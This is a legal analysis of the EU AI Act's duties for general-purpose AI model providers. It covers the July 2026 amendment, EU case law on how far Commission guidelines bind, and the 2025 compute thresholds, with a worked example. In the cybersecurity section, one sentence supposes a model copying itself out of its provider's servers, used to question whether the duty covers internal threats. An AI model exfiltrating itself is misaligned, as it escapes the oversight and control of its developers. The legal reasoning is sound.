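# European Commission Guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Interpretations of the EU AI Act

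## What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from prohibited practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. Most of the Act follows that scheme, but Chapter V regulates the large models on which many of those systems are built. Companies that develop these models have duties under the chapter once they bring a model to the EU market, whether or not they are based in the EU.

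The Act states developers' duties in broad terms. Some developers must keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and report "serious incidents", but the Act leaves open much of what both phrases mean. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Chapter V, and a voluntary Code of Practice appeared the same month. Technical standards may follow, and the EU's courts have final authority over how the Act is interpreted. The Act's wording is the first limit on how far any of these interpretations can go.

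### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot app, from the model, which is the trained network that produces the app's answers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, gives the definitions now in force. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be a component in many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

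A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that trains a model is therefore not a provider unless it also supplies the model to someone.

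The upper of Chapter V's two tiers covers models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this means an unchanged model could qualify one year and drop out the next because other models had improved. Article 51 makes the test easier to apply by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact capabilities condition or the provider learns that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of showing this.

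The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another factor is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it gives new reasons.

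Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition does not mention specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Article 56 leaves it to codes of practice to identify the types of systemic risk.

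### The duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. It contains four main duties:

- Write technical documentation and keep it current, for the AI Office and national authorities to request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, among them the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the compute used and the energy consumed.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
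- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect the reservations by which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

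Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and document that testing.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- Keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report the relevant information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
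- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Both articles offer the same ways of showing compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with a duty as far as the standard covers it. Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider that neither relies on one nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

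### Where careful lawyers could disagree

The first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A developer could stress "standardised" and argue that established tests are enough, because a protocol becomes standardised only after many people have used it. An opponent could stress "state of the art" and argue that the Article requires the best methods known today, even if only a few laboratories use them. Wording elsewhere in the Act gives the second reading some support. Articles 25 and 96 refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", whereas Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". The legislators may have meant to set a higher bar, or the omission may be an oversight. Testing methods for these models change within months, so the choice of reading could decide whether a provider has to run its evaluations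 again.

The risk assessment duty covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. On one reading, this includes dangers that arise before the model is released, since the word would otherwise add nothing. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A second reading, based on that exemption, still gives "development" a meaning: it covers further training of a model already on the market, or flaws that arose in training and cause harm after release.

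Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline, whereas Article 52 gives providers two weeks to give notice of a model with systemic risk. A provider could reasonably argue that it needs several weeks to find out what its model did and has no "relevant information" to send until then. An official could just as reasonably expect a first report within days, with corrections later. They might also disagree about whether there was anything to report, since Article 3 defines a serious incident by reference to an AI system and Article 55 is about models.

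Article 55 also requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but it does not specify which attackers the protection must stop. Keeping a criminal gang from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is much easier than keeping out a state intelligence service. The article also does not settle whether adequacy depends on the damage the model could do in the wrong hands, on what other companies spend, or on what the provider can afford. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers only outside threats. Requiring protection for the model suggests a concern with outside thieves and saboteurs, but a model that copied itself out of its provider's servers would be just as badly secured as a stolen one.

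Some of this vagueness looks deliberate. Article 56 assigns the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risk to codes of practice. Codes are easier to revise than a regulation, but relying on them means a developer cannot work out its duties from the Act alone.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V. The AI Office does this work within the Commission and is not a separate legal entity. Under Article 3, every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and gives opinions on codes and guidelines. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings but has no vote. Three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Court of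 Justice of the European Union makes the final interpretation of EU law and can review fines the Commission imposes.

The Commission writes the guidelines, assesses the Code and enforces the duties. Of the bodies just named, only the Court can overrule the Commission.

### The timetable

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, because its powers to supervise providers (Articles 88 to 94) and fine them (Article 101) began only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

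Because of the cut-off, a company that released a model in September 2025 had to comply at once and has faced possible enforcement since August 2026, while a company that released a similar model in July 2025 got two years to comply. The Act does not specify what happens when a provider updates an older model. Article 111 ends the comparable grace period for high-risk AI systems when their design changes significantly, but its paragraph on general-purpose models has no such rule.

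### The July 2026 amendment

The only relevant amendment to the Act so far is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators separated it from the package and sped up its passage so that new deadlines would take effect before 2 August 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

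The amendment's main purpose was to give more time to companies with high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the legislators moved most of the obligations for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and eased several requirements for smaller companies. Providers of general-purpose models got no extra time for their duties under Chapter V.

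One change outside Chapter V does affect many model developers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the Office therefore supervises both the chatbot and the model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision must also report serious incidents with those systems to the Office, a duty separate from the one in Article 55.

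The amendment changed only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice. The 2024 text of Articles 51 to 55 is unchanged, as are the definitions of "general-purpose AI model", "systemic risk" and "serious incident", and the Commission's powers over model providers in Articles 88 to 94 and 101.

Before July 2026, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission could then approve the code by an implementing act, a binding measure, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new paragraph, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish the result, but it can no longer approve a code. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in recital 41, part of the explanatory preamble, that formal approval was not strictly necessary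 because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". If a code proves inadequate, the Commission may still impose common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9).

Articles 53, 55 and 89 still refer to an "approved" code of practice, although Article 56 no longer provides a way to approve one. Recital 41 suggests an answer by saying that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, but this is almost certainly an error for Article 55(2).

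## What it means for an interpretation to bind

Lawyers commonly describe the Commission's guidelines as "not binding", and the preamble to the July 2026 amendment uses the similar phrase "limited legal effect" for codes of practice. Neither phrase tells a developer much, because a text can bind in at least five ways:

- It can be law for everyone it covers. The AI Act is law in this sense: a provider that disobeys it acts illegally, and courts throughout the EU must apply it.
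- It can limit the body that issued it. If the Commission publishes a method for calculating fines, it has to use that method or justify an exception.
- It can oblige courts to take it into account. A judge then has to consider the text but may still conclude that it is wrong.
- It can shift who must prove what. The presumption about training compute in Article 51 works this way: a provider above the threshold that thinks its model is harmless has to show why.
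- It can make departure costly without creating any duty. A company may follow an official's advice simply because the alternative is an investigation.

EU lawyers usually call only legislation and formal decisions "binding". A developer planning a release also needs to know what other effects a document can have, and on whom, because the same document can restrict the Commission without restricting a national court.

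### What the treaty makes binding

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that the EU's institutions can adopt. A regulation applies generally and binds in full in every member state. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to reach it, and a decision binds its addressees. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force.

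The AI Act is a regulation, so Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers without further national law. The Commission fines providers under Article 101 by decision, and a fined provider must pay unless a court intervenes, even if the Commission's reasoning comes straight from its guidelines.

Guidelines are not on the list. *Relying on EU Soft Law Before National Competition Authorities* (Stefan, 2013) groups them with notices and communications as "soft law", official texts that lack binding force but can still have legal or practical effects. The Commission has issued such texts in competition law since the 1960s, and most court cases about them concern that field or the related rules on government subsidies.

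There is a constitutional reason for not making the Commission's soft law binding. The Commission issues it without the Parliament or the Council, so if national authorities had to obey it, the Commission could in effect legislate alone. The Parliament and the Council chose the words "serious incident" and "adequate". The Commission can explain what it takes them to mean, but it cannot amend them by publishing a document. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission accepts this limit, describing its guidelines on what counts as an AI system as "not binding" and promising to update them with experience.

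### Courts must consider recommendations

The leading case on the legal effect of non-binding texts began as a dispute between Salvatore Grimaldi and Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund. Grimaldi wanted the Fund to recognise a hand condition that was not on the national list of occupational diseases. Two Commission recommendations to the member states, from 1962 and 1966, supported his claim, and the first proposed a common European list. The Brussels Labour Tribunal asked the Court of Justice what effect the recommendations had. In this procedure, called a preliminary ruling, a national court refers a question of EU law to the Court of Justice and then decides the dispute itself.

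In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the recommendations gave Grimaldi no rights he could enforce in a national court. But it held that national courts "are bound to take them into consideration" when they decide disputes. This duty applies in particular when a recommendation helps to interpret national measures that implement it, or when it is meant to supplement binding EU rules.

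Guidelines on the AI Act come close to that second purpose. If two companies went to a national court over which of them was the provider of a model, the judge would probably have to consider the Commission's guidelines on that question. This is not certain, because *Grimaldi* concerned recommendations, which the treaty names, and guidelines are a less formal kind of text.

It is unclear how much consideration is enough. As Stefan points out, the Court did not explain the phrase in *Grimaldi* and repeated it in later cases. Advocate General Kokott proposed an answer in *Expedia*, a 2012 competition case. (Advocates general are members of the Court who give an independent opinion before the judges rule.) In her view, national courts and authorities should examine the Commission's assessment and, whenever they diverge from it, give reasons that a court can review. The judges did not adopt her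 proposal. A developer can therefore expect a national judge to consider the guidelines, but cannot count on an explanation if the judge rejects them.

*Grimaldi* also established that a document's title does not decide its legal nature. A court has to examine the content and determine whether the institution intended it to bind. If the Commission used "guidelines" to impose a duty that is not in the Act, the title would not protect the document, although whether a developer could challenge it directly is a separate question.

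### The Commission must follow its own guidelines or explain why not

In the 1990s several manufacturers of insulated pipes for district heating ran a cartel. The Commission fined them using guidelines it had adopted after the cartel ended and the hearings in their case had taken place. The companies said that the Commission had previously based fines on a company's sales of the product concerned. The new method started with an amount based on the gravity of the offence, regardless of those sales. The companies complained that the Commission had changed the rules retroactively and defeated their legitimate expectations.

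The lower EU court rejected the complaint about retroactivity, reasoning that guidelines were not part of the legal framework for fines. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union called that premise "incorrect". The Court had already held that an administration's internal measures are "rules of practice", from which it may depart in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Court reasoned that this applied all the more to guidelines addressed to companies. The Commission "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion" by publishing such guidelines and announcing that they will apply to future cases.

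The guidelines therefore had legal effects, but these came from general principles of EU law, such as equal treatment, rather than from the document itself. The companies still lost, because the Commission may raise the level of fines at any time within the limits set by legislation, and the Court thought that businesses with access to legal advice should have foreseen that it might. The companies were also relying on the Commission's earlier practice, whereas the Commission had followed its published guidelines in their case.

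The Commission has discretion in setting a fine, because many different amounts would be lawful, but not in interpreting a term such as "serious incident", because the Court of Justice can overrule its reading entirely. The Commission can commit to enforcing the Act no further than its published reading, but doing so does not make the reading correct. Petit's *Rebates and Article 102 TFEU* quotes the legal scholar Joanne Scott's rule that guidance may never "narrow the scope of a binding provision laid down in law".

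### Other authorities and courts remain free

*Expedia* shows how little the Commission's commitment helps when someone else enforces the law. The French state railway, SNCF, and the travel company Expedia agreed to run an online travel agency together. Competitors complained, and the French Competition Authority fined both companies. Expedia replied that the agreement was too small to matter under the Commission's De Minimis Notice. The notice says that an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined market share is at most 10%, and that the Commission does not pursue such cases.

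The Court of Justice ruled in December 2012 that the French authority did not have to apply the notice. According to the official headnote in *Expedia* (2013), a national authority may act against an agreement below the thresholds if it appreciably restricts competition. Stefan reports the Court's reasons, which were that the notice disclaimed binding force on national courts and authorities, appeared in the part of the Official Journal that does not carry legislation, and recorded no promise by national authorities to follow it. The Court accepted that the Commission might violate legitimate expectations by departing from its own notice, but found no such problem when the French authority disregarded it.

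Stefan criticises this result because it makes a company's protection depend on which authority takes up its case. The criticism is fair as a matter of policy, but an authority that made no promise has not broken one, and binding it anyway would bring back the problem of the Commission legislating alone.

Three and a half years later the Court applied the same logic to governments. In September 2013 the Bank of Slovenia found that five banks did not have enough assets to repay their creditors and depositors. The government wanted to support them with public money. EU law calls this State aid, and it needs the Commission's approval. Under the Commission's Banking Communication, approval normally required losses to fall first on shareholders and on subordinated creditors, who get a higher return in exchange for being paid after ordinary creditors if the bank fails. Slovenia had written those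 conditions into its banking law, and in December the Bank of Slovenia wrote off both groups' holdings. Some of these investors challenged the law, and Slovenia's Constitutional Court asked the Court whether the communication bound member states.

In *Tadej Kotnik and Others v Državni zbor Republike Slovenije* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission's 2013 Banking Communication, which set conditions for state aid to banks, did not bind member states. The communication restricted only the Commission, which generally had to approve aid that met the conditions. A government could still propose aid that did not meet them, and the Commission could approve it in exceptional circumstances. If a government relied on such circumstances, the Commission had to examine them and give reasons for any refusal.

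In its press release on the case, *The Communication from the Commission on aid to the banking sector* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that member states did not have to impose losses on subordinated creditors, but that a state that chose not to would "take the risk" that the Commission declared the aid illegal. Slovenia avoided that risk by legislating to impose the losses, so private investors lost money partly because of a text that did not bind the state.

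The third case concerned a different kind of document, a statement of enforcement priorities. According to *The Post Danmark II judgment*, an analysis by the economic consultancy Oxera, the Danish postal company offered rebates to large senders of advertising mail in 2007 and 2008, and its only rival, Bring Citymail, left the market. Denmark's Competition Council found in 2009 that the company had abused its dominant position. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Post Danmark A/S mod Konkurrencerådet* (2015), on a reference from the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court.

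One of the Danish court's questions was about the "as-efficient-competitor test", which asks whether a dominant company's prices would drive out a rival with costs as low as its own. In a 2009 Guidance Paper, the Commission had said that it would normally intervene against low prices or rebates only if they could harm such a rival. As Petit reports, the Court replied that the Commission's administrative practice "is not binding on national competition authorities and courts". The Court also said that the law did not require the test in every case and that the test was only "one tool amongst others". Post Danmark dropped its lawsuit the following year and the original decision became final, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Post Danmark abused its dominant position* (2016).

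*Post Danmark II* left open whether the Commission itself had to use the test. Wouter Wils, a Commission official, stressed that the Guidance Paper only helped the Commission choose its cases and expressly said that it was not a statement of the law. In earlier work he had argued that the Commission must consider the merits of each case rather than apply such guidance automatically. Petit argues that the disclaimer changes nothing, because all soft law lacks the force of law whether or not it says so. When the Commission first published the paper, it also announced that it would "fully apply" the approach to future cases.

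Petit is more convincing on published commitments, because the Court in *Expedia* treated the De Minimis Notice as a limit on the Commission, and that notice also helps the Commission decide which cases not to pursue. Wils is right that guidance cannot replace judgment altogether, because under *Kotnik* the Commission may not give up its discretion by issuing guidelines. The two positions are compatible if the Commission has to follow its guidance in ordinary cases and give good reasons for departing from it in exceptional ones.

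Companies that sell AI systems can find themselves in Expedia's position, since national authorities enforce much of the Act. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, notes that these authorities should consider the Commission's guidelines but may read the law differently. His example is the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which exclude some mathematical optimisation methods and mention linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical techniques. Shrishak argues that the Act still covers a system that uses such techniques to decide who qualifies for public benefits. A supplier that relied on the exclusion could find that a national authority agrees with him.

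Model providers are better placed to rely on the guidelines on general-purpose models, because the Commission both wrote them and has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, including by deciding whether to fine a provider. The principle in *Dansk Rørindustri* therefore applies directly to the Commission.

### The argument for ignoring guidelines

A developer's lawyer might reason as follows:

1. Guidelines are not among the acts that Article 288 makes binding.
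2. They therefore cannot impose duties of their own on a developer.
3. A text that imposes no duties on a developer makes no difference to its legal position.
4. The developer may therefore ignore the guidelines.

Both premises are correct. The second closely follows *Kotnik*, where the Court of Justice found the Banking Communication incapable of "imposing independent obligations on the Member States". It would be odd if the Commission could use guidelines to impose such obligations on private companies but not on governments.

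The third premise is false. National courts may have to weigh the guidelines, and the Commission has to apply them or explain why not, so they affect how a case is likely to go and what arguments each side can use. A simpler objection is that the guidelines interpret duties that already exist. Suppose the Commission publishes a broad reading of "serious incident" and a developer decides not to report an event that falls within it. If the reading is correct, the developer has breached Article 55 of the Act and cannot defend itself by arguing that the guidelines were not binding. If the reading is wrong, there is no breach, but the developer may have to go through an investigation and a lawsuit to prove it.

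The conclusion is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Ignoring the guidelines is not itself an offence, but a developer that acts against them risks breaching the Act if its own reading is wrong. It can reasonably take that risk if it has a good argument and has prepared its evidence. *Kotnik* also gives it some grounds for insisting that the Commission consider its particular circumstances and not treat a departure from the guidelines as proof of a breach. The analogy is imperfect because *Kotnik* concerned State aid, where the treaty gives the Commission wide discretion to approve exceptions, whereas Article 55 imposes duties.

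A developer who follows the guidelines is not necessarily safe. Whether the guidelines bind the Commission, and whether that protects the developer, depends on what the Commission has promised and on who brings the case.

### When reliance on guidance protects a developer

EU law protects "legitimate expectations", which means that an institution that has given someone a firm assurance may not simply go back on it. In *Kotnik*, the Court of Justice held that the person must have received "precise, unconditional and consistent assurances" from authorised and reliable sources. The Slovenian investors had received none. Governments had rescued banks early in the financial crisis without making subordinated creditors pay, but the Court did not regard this as a promise that such creditors would never have to.

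The Commission had published a Leniency Notice offering lower fines to cartel members that cooperated, and had stated in it that companies could rely on it. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice agreed, but only for the percentage reduction, not for the method of calculating the fine to which the reduction applied. Two companies that had cooperated before the final notice was published claimed the better terms of an earlier draft. The Court rejected their claim because the document was clearly a draft.

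A model developer can therefore rely much more on a clear passage in adopted guidelines than on a draft, an official's remark or a year in which the Commission imposed no fines. Qualifications such as "normally" or "case by case" make a passage less useful because they let the Commission argue that it promised nothing definite.

Equal treatment does not depend on what a company expected. If the Commission applied its published reading to one developer and a stricter one to a competitor in the same position, it would have to justify the difference. The competitor would not need to show that it had read the guidelines or planned its business around them.

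How much these principles help depends on what goes wrong. For example, the guidelines might state plainly that a company does not become a provider by making a certain change to another company's model. Relying on that statement, a small developer might make the change and prepare none of the documentation that Article 53 requires. If the Commission fined the developer while the guidelines were still in place, the developer would have a strong case, because the Commission would be contradicting its own precise public statement.

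If the Commission instead revised the guidelines, the developer would have to adapt. *Dansk Rørindustri* gives it some protection for past conduct. The Court accepted that guidelines on fines can count as "law" under the rule against retroactive punishment, so a stricter version may not apply to earlier conduct unless the change was reasonably foreseeable. But the Court expects professional businesses to foresee a great deal, and the Commission has given plenty of warning by openly promising to update its guidelines. The developer also could not insist on a transition period. In *Kotnik* the Court held that an overriding public interest, in that case financial stability, can rule one out even if people had legitimate expectations. The Commission could make a similar argument about a dangerous model.

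The developer would be in a harder position if the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's reading in a case brought by someone else. As Petit explains, the Court's interpretation of a provision applies from the day that provision came into force, so the developer would have been a provider all along and would have to prepare the missing documentation. A fine for the period in which it followed the Commission's published reading would still be difficult to defend. The Commission has sometimes promised in advance not to impose such fines. It revised the De Minimis Notice after *Expedia*, because the Court had also held that agreements with an anti-competitive purpose are never minor. Under the revised notice, the Commission does not fine companies that believed in good faith that they were below the thresholds, according to vLex's *Commission Adopts De Minimis Notice For Minor Agreements*.

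Neither principle would help the developer much against a private opponent, because the opponent and the court never promised to follow the Commission's reading of the Act. If a customer sued the developer in a national court for failing to supply documentation, the judge would have to consider the guidelines, as in *Grimaldi*, but could decide that the Commission had misread the Act.

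## The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, two weeks before the duties in Chapter V began to apply. They are mainly about who has those duties. A company can use them to work out whether its model is general-purpose, whether the company is the model's provider, and whether an open-source release qualifies for an exemption. The Commission left the Code of Practice to cover most of the detail on how to carry out the duties.

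### Drafting and legal status

Article 96(1) of the Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The Commission held a public consultation on the 2025 guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and presented an early version to the member states on 30 June. It also took advice from experts recruited by its in-house research service. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), these experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which may pose systemic risks. Their six reports were published in October 2025, and some propose different tests from those the Commission adopted.

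The European Commission states that the guidelines are "not binding for providers of general-purpose AI models" and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it also announces that it will base its enforcement on them. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, an announcement of this kind limited the Commission's freedom to depart from its own guidelines. Here, however, the Commission adds that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". A developer can hold the Commission to the general approach but can rely less on the guidelines if its case is unusual.

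The document has a slightly odd formal status, as an annex to a decision approving the content of a "draft Communication". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, formal adoption was to follow once the text had been translated into all EU languages. Those translations have since appeared. The word "draft" could matter because the Court refused in *Dansk Rørindustri* to let companies rely on a draft. The Commission would now have trouble arguing that the guidelines are only a draft, because its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes them as issued and directs companies that have not signed the Code to file the compliance reports outlined in them.

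### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks, but gives no way to measure either. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list the capabilities a model must have, so it chose an "indicative criterion" with two parts. The first is that the model's training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. The second is that the model can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text.

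The amount of computation used in training, or "training compute", reflects both the size of a model and the quantity of its training data, and companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) should count as general-purpose if they were trained on a large amount of data. An annex to the guidelines calculates the training compute of eight unnamed models of very roughly that size, with results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

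The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the April draft had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²². The Commission explains in a footnote that academics and non-profit groups had trained several of its original reference models only for research. It decided that such models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

The final threshold of 10²³ does not match the recital well. One model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A developer of a model like the first one could not be sure that a court would prefer the Commission's number to the legislators' explanation in the recital.

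The Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, nor is one that only plays chess or sharpens images. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. This second exception will probably matter more as training methods improve and developers can build more capable models with less compute. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

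### How the 10²⁵ presumption differs

The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the 10²³ figure in the guidelines. The Parliament and the Council wrote the higher threshold into Article 51, so it binds providers, courts and the Commission. The Commission can change it only by a delegated act, a binding measure that the Parliament or the Council can block. A court can reject the 10²³ figure, and the Commission can change it by publishing new guidelines.

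The two thresholds also place the burden of proof on different parties. If a developer with a model at 2 × 10²³ FLOP denies that the model is general-purpose, the Commission has to show that it meets the definition in Article 3. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has to rebut a presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission says it will assess whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and does not contain the word "manifestly", so a developer that lost on this ground could complain that the Commission had applied a stricter test than the Act sets.

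The Commission considers that safety measures do not help a developer avoid classification, because risks that are under control still exist and someone must keep controlling them. The developer must also comply while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. The April draft had no such procedure for contesting classification, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird.

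For the 10²³ threshold, a developer must count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it must count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples that the developer discards. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The law firm DLA Piper advises that developers of a distilled model must take the parent model's compute into account, but the annex lists that compute as something providers need not include.

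Developers must estimate training compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. They may use any method that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

### Which company is the provider

Many companies sell products based on a model that someone else trained. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The customer then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including summarizing training data that it may never have seen.

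Customers also modify models, most often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. The Act does not specify when a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider. The Commission considers the customer a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

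If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate the computation used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. It chose a fraction for the main rule because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one. Under a fixed threshold, minor changes to large models would have counted, while major changes to small models would not.

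The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission regards a developer's model as the same model however much the developer retrains it after the initial training run. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it can be hard to tell who is modifying it. The Commission says that control over the model's weights may be an important factor in such cases.

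A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties under Article 53. It must document its own changes and summarise only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

### A worked example

For large language models of a standard design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

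C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each parameter and token. Producing an output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so using the total for P would overstate their compute.

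Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the model generates text, so it almost certainly counts as one. The estimate is below 10²⁵, and would be even if the true figure were 30% higher. The Act therefore does not presume that the model has systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it as such.

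A second company trains this model further and sells the new version under its own name. A third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the number of parameters has not changed, the company would reach that figure by training on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used. The table shows four possibilities.

| Further training | Compute used | Threshold | Result under the indicative criteria |
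|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, original compute known | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider |
| 100 billion tokens, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 4.2 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | Provider |
| 6 trillion tokens, original compute known | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Provider |
| 10 trillion tokens, original compute known | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Provider of a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

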